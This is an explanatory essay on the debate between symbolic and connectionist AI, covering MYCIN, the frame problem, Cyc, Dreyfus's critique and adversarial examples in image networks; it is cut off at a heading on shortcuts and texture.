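# Symbolic and Connectionist AI: The Debate and Its Bearing on Robustness and Generalisation

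## Two approaches: written rules and trained networks

Symbolic AI and connectionism are two approaches to building artificial intelligence. Symbolic AI stores knowledge as explicit symbols and reasons by applying rules to them, roughly as a person works through a proof or a tax form. Connectionism uses networks of simple units joined by weighted connections, and a learning procedure sets the weights from examples. Work on both goes back to the 1940s and 1950s, and researchers have argued about their merits for most of the time since. Much of the argument concerns robustness (whether a system still behaves correctly when conditions change in ways that should not matter or that nobody foresaw) and generalisation (whether it does well on cases outside its training examples).

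### Symbols, rules and search

Symbolic AI is also called "Good Old-Fashioned AI" or GOFAI, a name the philosopher John Haugeland coined in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. Haugeland attributed to it the claims that people deal intelligently with things because they can think about them reasonably, and that thinking reasonably is the automatic manipulation of symbols inside the head.

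The usual definition is older and comes from *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), the printed version of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's lecture for the 1975 Turing Award, computing's main prize. Newell and Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, defined a physical symbol system. Its symbols are physical patterns, such as states of a computer's memory, that combine into expressions. The system has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if holding the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. An expression can also designate a process. The system interprets the expression when it carries out that process, which is how a stored rule takes effect.

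Suppose a program holds two expressions, "Christopher is a parent of Victoria" and "Victoria is a parent of Colin", and a rule that if X is a parent of Y, and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z. The program matches the rule against its expressions, attaches "Christopher" to X, "Victoria" to Y and "Colin" to Z (variable binding), and writes a new expression, "Christopher is a grandparent of Colin". The step works because "Victoria" is the same token in both places. It would work equally well for names the programmer had never heard of. The rule is itself an expression, so a person can read it, and another part of the program can change it.

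Newell and Simon put forward the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that being such a system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Necessity here means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. Sufficiency means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. They offered this as an empirical claim that could be false, and compared it with the germ theory of disease, which guides researchers to look for a particular kind of cause.

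The hypothesis is informative only if "symbol" is defined fairly strictly. Every digital computer manipulates ones and zeros, and most neural networks run on digital computers, so if a bit counts as a symbol, almost anything that computes is a symbol system. In this debate, a symbol is a discrete token that stands for something and keeps its identity in every expression that contains it, as "Victoria" does.

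Newell and Simon proposed that a system solves problems by heuristic search, since having the right symbols is not enough. In their account, stating a problem means giving a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates, and solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. In chess, the test for a win (checkmate) is easy to write down, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves. A program therefore has to propose moves, look ahead and judge the resulting positions by imperfect measures. Because its time is limited, its success depends on how early it tries promising candidates.

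### Units, weights and learning

A connectionist network starts with units rather than symbolic expressions. Each unit holds a single number, its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it by the weight on that connection, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. Units are usually arranged in layers, with input units set by the outside world, output units that give the answer, and hidden units in between.

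Learning consists of changing the weights and biases. The method that made this practical for networks with hidden units is back-propagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, brought to a wide audience. (David Parker and Yann Le Cun had arrived at variants independently.) The network starts with small random weights. Someone presents an input, the activations pass forward through the layers, and the procedure compares the output with the desired one. The total error is

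E = ½ Σ (actual output − desired output)²,

summed over all output units and all examples. The procedure then calculates, for every weight, how E would change if that weight rose slightly, and it moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers E. This is gradient descent.

With the S-shaped function these networks used, an output unit's error signal is (target − output) × output × (1 − output). If the target is 1 and the output is 0.6, the signal is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096. With a step size of 0.5, a weight from a fully active unit grows by 0.5 × 0.096 = 0.048. Hidden units have no targets, so each gets its error signal from the units it feeds, in proportion to the connecting weights. The errors therefore travel backwards from output to input.

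The 1986 paper also illustrates what hidden units come to represent. Rumelhart and colleagues took two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in total, and wrote them as 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt...". Each person and each relationship had its own input unit. The input units for people fed a layer of only six hidden units, so the network could not use a separate hidden unit for each person. After 1,500 passes through the training examples, one of the six mainly separated English people from Italians, another tracked a person's generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. The network learned these categories without being given them. It represented each person as a pattern over the six units, and each unit took part in the patterns of many people. This is called *distributed representation*.

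Rumelhart and colleagues trained this network on 100 of the 104 facts, and it got the other four right. Four facts is a very small test, but their explanation is plausible: an English person and the matching Italian had similar patterns, so what the network learned about one tree carried over to the other.

Modern networks use the same kind of representation at a far larger scale. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) shows one sentence in two forms, as a tree of discrete words and as a long row of decimals like those a network uses. The decimals look useless for grammar or logic, yet networks now lead in language, mathematics and programming. Much of the present debate is about how to explain this.

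Ashok Goel, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks the names of the two camps are misleading. In his view, the symbolic school is committed to knowledge and its use in reasoning, with modest amounts of data, while connectionists are committed to learning associations from large amounts of data with little prior knowledge. This resembles the old philosophical dispute between rationalists and empiricists. Goel adds that the two sides can disagree about what the same network contains. If an image-recognition network is designed to recognise an object anywhere in a picture, a connectionist sees a system that learned from data, while a symbolist points to the knowledge its designers built into the wiring.

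### One function, done both ways

The exclusive-or function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A symbolic program can compute it with a one-line rule that outputs 1 if x1 or x2 is 1 but not both. The rule gives the right output in all four cases.

A network can do the same with two hidden units and one output unit. Let step(z) be 1 when z is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. Then set

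h1 = step(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

h2 = step(x1 + x2 − 1.5)

output = step(h1 − h2 − 0.5)

The unit h1 comes on when at least one input is on, and h2 comes on only when both are. The output unit comes on when h1 is on and h2 is off.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 − 0.5 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

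So a network can carry out a rule. Here h1 computes "or", h2 computes "and", and the output unit computes "h1 and not h2".

A single unit cannot compute exclusive-or. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made this limitation famous in *Perceptrons* (1969), a mathematical study of networks without trainable hidden units. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b > 0 and 0 otherwise. To output 0 when both inputs are 0, it needs b ≤ 0. To output 1 when only one input is 1, it needs w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0, which add up to w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. To output 0 when both inputs are 1, it needs w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0. Subtracting this from the previous inequality gives b > 0, which contradicts b ≤ 0, so no weights work. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams explain the intuition in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985). A network without hidden units maps similar inputs to similar outputs,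 but exclusive-or requires the same output for the inputs that have least in common.

Minsky and Papert knew about the remedy, though popular accounts sometimes leave this out. As the 1985 report acknowledges, they pointed out that enough hidden units, with the right connections, allow any mapping from inputs to outputs. They lacked a dependable way to learn those connections. Back-propagation supplied one, though without a guarantee, because gradient descent can settle in a state where the answer is still wrong but every small change makes the error worse. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times, and this happened only twice.

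In one successful run, the network reached a solution after 558 passes through the four cases. It had a single hidden unit, plus direct connections from the inputs to the output, and its solution differed from the scheme in the table. The output unit was on by default. The hidden unit came on only when both inputs were off, and it then switched the output off. When both inputs were on, the direct connections switched the output off. The scheme in the table is the smallest case of a solution found for parity, the problem of telling whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. In that solution, the hidden units came to act as a counter.

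These experiments show that learning can find a correct procedure that nobody wrote down. They do not test generalisation, because the networks were trained on every possible input. They also do not settle whether a trained network contains the rule or only behaves in accordance with it. In the symbolic program the rule is an expression that people can find, read and edit, whereas the trained network has only weights, and an analyst had to work out what they do. Some symbolists accept that networks can carry out rules, because they would then see the network as just the hardware on which a symbol system runs.

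### Three levels of description

In the 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information, and this separation makes the two camps' claims easier to compare. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The one-line program, the network in the table and the network that learned for 558 passes all compute exclusive-or, so they are identical at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. They could all run on the same chip or on different ones.

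People often talk past each other over claims such as "language has a grammar". This may describe the problem that a speaker solves, which is compatible with almost any machinery, or it may mean that the speaker's head contains stored grammatical rules, which is a much stronger claim. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) propose to settle the dispute along this line, with symbolic systems describing the problems that minds face and neural networks describing how minds approximately solve them. Newell and Simon's hypothesis would then have to be weakened, because it says that the intelligent machinery itself is a symbol system. According to Goel, most symbolists accept Marr's scheme and many connectionists do not. Connectionists argue that the hardware matters from the bottom up, and that massively parallel hardware may suit procedures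 quite different from those a symbolist would write.

### Generalisation and the training distribution

Generalisation is performing well on cases that were not in the training examples. The examples alone never determine how a system should generalise. For instance, the first three rows of exclusive-or (0 for no inputs on, 1 for either input alone) fit both "exactly one" and "at least one", which give different answers for the fourth row, where both inputs are on. A single unit that fits the first three rows must answer 1 on the fourth, as the inequalities above show. A network with hidden units could answer 0 or 1. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one generalisation over others that fit the same examples.

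The training distribution is the range and mixture of cases from which the training examples come. If a network trains on photographs taken in daylight, a new daylight photograph comes from the same distribution, but a photograph taken at night is out of distribution. Success on new daylight photographs is weak evidence of success on night ones. The same limit applies to almost any reported score, because researchers usually test a system on examples held back from the same collection as its training data.

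### Transformers and language models

A transformer is a kind of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. It represents tokens, which are words or pieces of words, as long lists of numbers, and updates each token's representation using information from the others in the sequence. For every token, the network computes three more lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another's key, the more the other's value contributes to the first token's representation. This operation, called attention, repeats over many layers. Griffiths and colleagues liken it to memory addressing in an ordinary computer, where information in one place points to information in another. Attention gives a network something close to a basic tool of symbolic computing, though the network's weights still come from training.

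A large language model is a network, nearly always a transformer, that is trained on text to predict the next token from the ones before it. These models have billions or sometimes trillions of weights, and developers routinely train them on trillions of tokens. Further training teaches them to follow instructions and to work through a problem in written steps before answering.

In-context learning is the ability of a trained language model to pick up a new task from examples in its input. Given the text "tall, short; early, late; hot," a model will probably continue with "cold". Its weights do not change, so the learning happens entirely in how the network processes the input and is lost when the examples are removed. This matters when counting how many examples a model needs, because three in the input may be enough, but only after training on an enormous quantity of other text.

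### A short history

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of idealised neurons could compute logical functions. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron could learn from examples, though only in its final layer of connections. Symbolic AI also took shape in the 1950s, after programmers had found ways to make one piece of memory refer to another. The 1969 book *Perceptrons* helped turn research away from networks, and symbolic methods led the field for some fifteen years. In the 1980s companies adopted expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules.

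Neural networks returned to favour in 1986, with back-propagation and the *Parallel Distributed Processing* volumes edited by Rumelhart and James McClelland. Two years later the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn objected that networks could not explain why someone who can think one thought can also think related ones. Goel, a doctoral student at the time, recalls the excitement and thinks many of today's arguments repeat those of that period.

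Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, became dominant after 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-classification contest by a wide margin. The transformer followed in 2017 and large language models soon after. These descend directly from the 1980s work, as *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) acknowledges while defending the old objection. In about 2021 Goel wrote that all of connectionism's known successes were in narrow recognition and classification. That is no longer true, because language models can now write working programs.

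### Minds and machines

The debate mixes a psychological question, how human minds work, with an engineering one, how to build capable machines. Newell and Simon kept the evidence for each apart. They cited programs that played chess or solved puzzles as evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence. For evidence that such systems are necessary, they asked whether human thinking could be explained as the work of a symbol system. The same program could serve both purposes. One example was their General Problem Solver. They took many of its ideas from records of people thinking aloud as they worked on problems.

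Back-propagation has been far more useful as an engineering method than as a model of the brain. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote in 1986 that the procedure, in its form at the time, was "not a plausible model of learning in brains". This was a serious limitation for psychology, but engineers still used the method, and most of today's AI depends on it.

Evidence about one question can still bear on the other, but the inference needs care. A familiar argument for symbols in the mind is that people readily combine familiar ideas in new ways, and only symbol systems can do this, so people must be symbol systems. Griffiths and colleagues dispute the second premise. If trained networks combine ideas about as well as people do, the human ability no longer proves that there are symbols in the head. This would not prove that symbols are absent either, since two systems can behave alike and work differently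 inside, as the exclusive-or networks do. The trained networks also learned from text and code that people wrote, much of it governed by grammar or logic, so their abilities may owe much to symbolic systems outside them. Engineers do not need to settle this, because a machine that reasons well is useful whether or not it reasons as people do.

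## How hand-written rule systems break

Anyone who builds a reasoning program by hand has to decide in advance what it will need. The expert systems of the 1980s are good evidence of how well that can work and how it fails. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called expert systems "brittle" in a 1984 lecture, *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. He meant that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limits.

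Brittleness, then, is the abrupt failure of a rule system outside the cases its authors wrote rules for. Ordinary error happens inside that scope. A condition in a rule is slightly wrong, say, and the program misjudges some share of familiar cases. Its authors can measure that share and correct the rule. Tests on familiar cases do not measure brittleness at all, because a program can get every one of them right and then fail on a neighbouring case, with an answer that looks just like its good ones. (Connectionists hoped for "graceful degradation" from networks, a gradual loss of accuracy instead of a sudden one.)

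### MYCIN, step by step

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and, later, meningitis. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) describes how it worked. MYCIN began with about 200 if-then rules drawn from interviews with specialists, and had almost 500 by 1978. In one typical rule, if an organism's stain is gram-negative, its shape is a rod and it grows in air, then there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria.

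MYCIN used backward chaining, working back from a goal to the rules that could establish it. Its top rule recommended treatment if the patient had an organism that required it. To check that condition, the program looked for rules that concluded something about it and found one for organisms that cause significant disease. It then checked the rules about significance, one of which applied if the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule concluded where a sample came from, so the program asked the doctor. Each answer let a rule fire or fail, and the program used the result to evaluate the rule that had needed it. The order of the questions followed from the rules and the patient, so nobody had to write it out.

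Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so each conclusion carries a certainty factor, a number from −1 (disproved) to +1 (certain). Suppose the program is certain that the stain is gram-negative (1.0), fairly sure of the rod shape (0.8) and less sure about growth in air (0.6). The rule takes the lowest of the three, 0.6, and multiplies it by its own strength of 0.8, which gives 0.48. When two rules support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines their factors X and Y as

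X + Y × (1 − X).

Two rules that support a conclusion at 0.6 and 0.5 therefore combine to 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The second rule closes half of the remaining gap to certainty, and the order of the rules makes no difference.

MYCIN's certainty factors look like probabilities but do not behave like them. *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* proved that their original definition contradicts the formula that combines them. MYCIN also treated any factor of 0.2 or less as no evidence, to avoid asking doctors pointless questions. Two rules at 0.1 combine to 0.19, which has no effect, but a third rule at 0.1 raises the total to 0.271, and the program acts on it.

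In practice, the recommended treatments did not depend heavily on the exact numbers. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, an account from inside the project, describes an experiment in which Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded every factor to a coarser scale and reran ten meningitis cases. Even when they allowed only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, the recommended treatment changed in just three cases, although the list of suspected organisms changed in nine. One drug often covers several organisms, so a somewhat wrong diagnosis could still lead to the right prescription.

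### How MYCIN compared with physicians

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports an earlier blinded comparison that used the same ten cases. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records and summarised each one. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student all prescribed from the summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program.

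| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% |
| Best of the five Stanford specialists | 50 | 62.5% |
| Research fellow | 48 | 60% |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 57.5% |
| Resident | 36 | 45% |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 | 42.5% |
| Medical student | 24 | 30% |

MYCIN also covered every treatable organism, which only four of the nine human prescribers did. The study supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists on this kind of case, but not that it was better than the best of them, since the gap was two ratings out of 80 on ten patients. The evaluators also disagreed a great deal. In one case, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of the eight evaluators would have done, but the other four rated this unacceptable because they wanted a second drug as well.

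Within its field, MYCIN tolerated missing information fairly well. One patient had purpura, purple spots from bleeding under the skin, which suggested meningococcal meningitis. Yu and colleagues note that the program would have treated for that disease even if the doctor had overlooked the spots, because the patient's age and spinal fluid also suggested it. They attributed this to redundancy in the rules. Several rules led to most important conclusions, so one missing or wrong finding rarely mattered.

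### A case no rule covers

McCarthy told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines. It recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die first, because cholera kills through diarrhoea, which a doctor has to treat immediately.

MYCIN had symbols for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and drugs, but none for illness or death. It therefore could not represent the fact that the cholera patient would die before the treatment worked, and it could not detect that this fact was missing. The failure did not come from a wrong rule, which would have been much easier to fix. A doctor who knows about cholera would look elsewhere for the rest of the treatment, and McCarthy thought the program did reasonably well as long as its user had the common sense it lacked.

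MYCIN failed differently when a doctor entered an organism it did not know. Shortliffe explains that the program compared each typed answer with a list of expected ones, then with a dictionary of synonyms, and then tried to correct the spelling. If all that failed, it rejected the answer and asked again. Researchers identified the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was complete, so the program would have replied "unrecognized response" to its name. This is unhelpful but much safer than the cholera advice, because the doctor can see that the program does not know the organism.

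*Major Lessons from This Work*, the MYCIN team's retrospective, accepts that nobody can guarantee that such a rule set is complete. It recommends the method for problems with a "closed world", where a bounded vocabulary covers everything that may arise. The team had planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and it retired the infectious-disease rules in 1978. Experts gave McCarthy different reasons why MYCIN was not used. Some worried about keeping the rules up to date, and others objected that the program was unaware of its own limitations.

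### The frame problem

In their 1969 paper *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into an obstacle to the natural remedy of writing more rules about how the world works. They were using logic to describe actions and their effects, and wanted to prove that one person could get into conversation with another by telephone. The proof failed until they added an assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. A logical proof can conclude only what follows from the stated facts, and theirs did not imply that the person would still have the telephone.

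A frame axiom states that an action leaves some fact unchanged, and the frame problem is how to avoid writing enormous numbers of them. Each pair of an action and a fact needs two axioms, one for when the fact was true and stays true, and one for when it was false and stays false. With 100 actions and 100 facts, someone has to write roughly 2 × 100 × 100 = 20,000 axioms.

Planning programs avoided the problem by convention. STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, gave each action a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete, and left everything else unchanged. Logicians wanted an equally compact method with a precise meaning, and many tried a default rule that facts persist unless something changes them. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in the 1980s that this rule could fail to give the intended conclusion. In their example, someone loads a gun,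 waits, and then fires it at a victim. In the intended story, the gun stays loaded and the victim dies. But a logic that only minimises unexplained changes also allows a story in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim lives. Each story breaks the default once, so the logic does not favour either.

Raymond Reiter published a neater solution in 1991, which uses one axiom for each fact:

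a fact holds after an action ⇔ the action makes it true, or it held before and the action does not make it false.

For a door, this means that it is open after an action if the action opened it, or if it was already open and the action did not close it. The example then needs 100 of these axioms and 100 more that state when each action is possible, so about 200 instead of 20,000. Reiter called this a simple solution "(sometimes)" in the paper's title. The axioms work only if their author has listed every way each fact can change. If the author forgot that wind can shut a door, the program will correctly deduce from its axioms that a door shut by the wind is still open.

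### The qualification problem and Cyc

Actions also have more preconditions than anyone could list, which is known as the qualification problem. McCarthy illustrated it in 1980 with a well-known puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a rowing boat. The boat will carry them across only if it does not leak, the oars are not missing, and nothing else is wrong. McCarthy proposed a form of reasoning called circumscription, which assumes there are no more abnormal things than the known facts require. A program can then conclude that the boat works, and withdraw that conclusion if told of a leak. This makes the rule much shorter, but someone still has to tell the program that a leak can stop a boat from working.

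So the remedies for both problems depend on a large stock of everyday knowledge, which the Cyc project set out to write down. Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and moved it to a company, Cycorp, ten years later. Lenat blamed brittleness on the narrowness of expert systems. A person in an unfamiliar situation falls back on more general knowledge, or on an analogy with something quite different, and Lenat thought a program could do the same if people first gave it enough knowledge. The plan was for staff to enter facts and rules by hand until the program could learn the rest by reading.

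By 2017 Cyc contained roughly 1.5 million concepts and more than 20 million facts and rules, after well over 1,000 person-years of work. It could draw inferences that keyword matching misses. For example, it could use rules about parents, love and children's achievements to match a search for a happy person to a caption about a man watching his daughter learn to walk. Cycorp sold systems to businesses and government agencies. But the project did not reach its original aim. Hand entry remained the foundation for decades, and Cyc did not become the general layer of common sense beneath other programs. Cyc had few public tests, and none like the blinded trial of MYCIN, so it is hard to tell how often its breadth prevented a brittle failure.

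Cyc was only one design, so it does not prove that common sense cannot be put into symbols. It did show that the work is enormous and that nobody can easily tell when it is finished. Language models have since picked up a great deal of everyday knowledge from text without anyone entering it fact by fact, so the amount of work alone makes building such a system by hand hard to justify. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) still see a use for ideas from Cyc in making language models more trustworthy. They advocate combining symbolic and neural methods, but concede that hand-written logic fell short because knowledge is almost never complete, few general statements hold without exception, and the data from cameras and microphones are too varied, since even a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels can take 2^256 different forms.

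### Dreyfus's objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought hand-written rules had a deeper problem than cost. In *Alchemy and AI* (1965), *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and, with his brother Stuart, *Mind over Machine* (1986), he distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. Beginners follow rules, as when a learner driver changes gear at a fixed speed. With practice, the driver responds to the sound of the engine and the feel of the road, and eventually just changes gear at the right moment. On this view, the rule an expert gives an interviewer is not what produces the expert's skill, and a program that contains the rule has only the beginner's version of the skill.

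Dreyfus also argued that rules alone cannot settle what is relevant. A rule applies only in suitable circumstances, and somebody has to judge whether the present ones are suitable. If that judgement follows another rule, that rule has conditions of its own, and so on. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because their bodies, needs and culture already make some things stand out as important. He held that adding facts will not produce this background, because it is not a list of facts.

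The symbolic side made several replies, some of them personal. In 1967 Seymour Papert arranged a chess game between Dreyfus and a program called Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost. This settled little, because Dreyfus had described the weak programs of the time and had not claimed that computers would never play well. McCarthy made the more substantial argument that a program does not have to store knowledge in the form people do, so the driver's inability to state a rule does not prove that no adequate rule exists. In Marr's terms, two systems can solve the same problem by different procedures. Simon added that intuition is recognition. On this account a chess master has stored tens of thousands of patterns, each linked to a promising response, much like an if-then rule. A computer stops the regress by matching patterns mechanically, with no further rule about how to match.

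MYCIN offers some support to each side of the dispute. *Mind over Machine* predicted that expert systems would reach competence but not expertise, yet evaluators rated MYCIN's prescriptions as highly as those of specialists. This counts against Dreyfus's claim about performance. But MYCIN worked from written summaries, which required a physician to examine the patient, decide what was worth recording, and put it into words the program could match. Mechanical matching stops the regress only after someone has turned the situation into symbols, and Dreyfus's argument applies most strongly to that step. Rodney Brooks later applied a similar doubt to robotics by building robots without a central description of the world.

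The argument is also narrower than the title *What Computers Can't Do* suggests. It concerns explicit rules, and a network that learns from examples does not need anyone to state the skill as rules. Dreyfus saw this and was more sympathetic to networks, though he doubted that they would generalise as people do.

### What explicit rules guarantee

Hand-written rules can be exactly right within their scope, which is hard to achieve by other means. In school addition, for example, a table with 200 entries gives the digit to write and the digit to carry for every pair of digits, with or without a carry from the previous column. If the result is right up to one column, the table makes it right in the next, so it is right for numbers of any length. A program that follows this procedure will add two million-digit numbers correctly, given enough memory and time, even if nobody has ever tried numbers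 that long. No set of test cases could establish that it works for every length. Proof checkers, programs that verify every step of a mathematical proof, also depend on rules that are exactly right.

The guarantee covers only the step from rules to conclusions. If a premise is false, the system will derive false conclusions just as reliably, as with the door and the wind. The guarantee also does not limit how long a search takes, and a search that is exact in principle may take far too long to finish.

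People can also inspect the steps. When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type RULE to see the rule behind it or WHY to see the chain of reasoning that had led to it. A specialist who disagreed could find the responsible rule and change it, which is much harder with a trained network. However, *Major Lessons from This Work* points out that this openness was limited, because MYCIN's rules did not distinguish between definitions, causes and statistical coincidences. One rule advised against tetracycline for young children because the drug discolours developing teeth, but it mentioned only the child's age and the drug, so a doctor could see that the rule had fired without learning the reason for it.

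## How trained networks break under small or irrelevant changes

Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) recount in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that cognitive scientists proposed connectionist networks with hidden units partly as a way to generalise without the brittleness of symbolic programs. These scientists hoped for graceful degradation, in which performance worsens only gradually when input is noisy or units fail.

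### Graceful degradation

This hope came from distributed representation. Suppose 100 hidden units each add 0.05 to the total of an output unit, which comes on when its total exceeds 2.5. The total is normally 5. If ten units fail, it drops to 4.5 and the output unit stays on, and it goes off only when half the units have failed. In a real network some inputs produce totals closer to the threshold than others, so errors appear a few at a time as the damage grows. A rule-based program can lose much more at once. If it loses its only rule about grandparents, it can draw no conclusions about them. Rumelhart and McClelland's group emphasised this contrast in 1986, partly because brain damage also tends to weaken an ability rather than remove a single fact.

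The contrast between symbolic systems and networks is not absolute, since MYCIN's overlapping rules let it tolerate some missing findings. But trained networks largely tolerate random noise, as the connectionists expected. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports that a classifier still got 51% right on digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after so much random noise was added that a person could hardly read them.

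### Adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues also took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimisation procedure to find very small changes to the pixels that would produce a wrong label. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one demonstration, they altered photographs that AlexNet had recognised, and it labelled every altered version "ostrich", although the altered photographs looked the same as the originals to a person. Inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer are called adversarial examples.

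The figures below are for one MNIST network with two hidden layers. The size of a change is the typical amount each pixel changes, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Change to each digit | Size | Digits misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.1 | 0% |
| Random noise | 0.3 | 4.3% |
| Change computed to fool this network | 0.065 | 100% |

So the same network degraded gracefully under noise and failed completely under a much smaller change chosen to fool it.

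The changes often fooled networks they were not designed for. When Szegedy and colleagues computed changes of size 0.1 to fool a simple linear classifier, 27.3% of the altered digits also fooled the network in the table, which made no errors under random noise of the same size. Some changes designed for one network also fooled another that had trained on entirely different digits. The weakness therefore could not be specific to one network or one training set.

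### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose someone may change each input by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to lower every input with a positive weight by ε and raise every input with a negative weight by ε. The score then falls by

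ε × Σ|w|,

where Σ|w| is the sum of the sizes of all the weights. With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the score falls by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0. If the classifier answers "cat" whenever the score is above zero, an image with a score of 0.6 drops to −0.4 and is no longer a cat, although no input moved by more than 0.01.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically shifts by only 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.03. The shift from deliberately chosen changes grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random shift grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. The gap can therefore be large for photographs, which have a great many pixels.

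Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks with hidden layers behave almost linearly, because designers favour nearly linear units, which are easier to train. They tested this with a quick method that uses back-propagation to calculate whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the network's error, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises it, in a single step. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, people can still read the digits, but a network misclassified 89.4% of them and assigned an average probability of 97.6% to its wrong answers.

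The method's success does not prove the explanation. Many networks consist of units that are either off or exactly linear, which divides the possible inputs into regions where the whole network is linear. If Goodfellow and colleagues are right, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that a network bends more along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The arithmetic still shows that many tiny changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why networks with hidden layers fail.

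### Real features that people do not use

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued instead, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), that photographs contain faint patterns that predict what is in them, and that networks learn these patterns because they are useful. People do not notice the patterns, which are non-robust: a tiny change can reverse them.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, altered it slightly until a network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this across the training set with randomly chosen wrong classes, so nearly all the labels looked like mistakes to a person. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right, where guessing would give 10%. The new network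 could have learned to tell real cats from real dogs only from the tiny alterations, so these must have carried information about the classes.

This also explains why adversarial examples transfer, since networks that learn from similar photographs will pick up similar patterns. It does not explain every case, because some adversarial examples seem to be plain flaws. The computer scientist Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples that fool one network but not others, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful.

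People can sometimes recognise patterns in the changes that fool a network. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes averaging the changes that several networks produced for the same image, which removes much of the noise specific to each network. For a photograph of a tree frog, the average contained a recognisable frog shape. When the researchers subtracted it from the photograph, a network that had classified the original correctly classified the altered version as an African chameleon.

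### Shortcuts and texture

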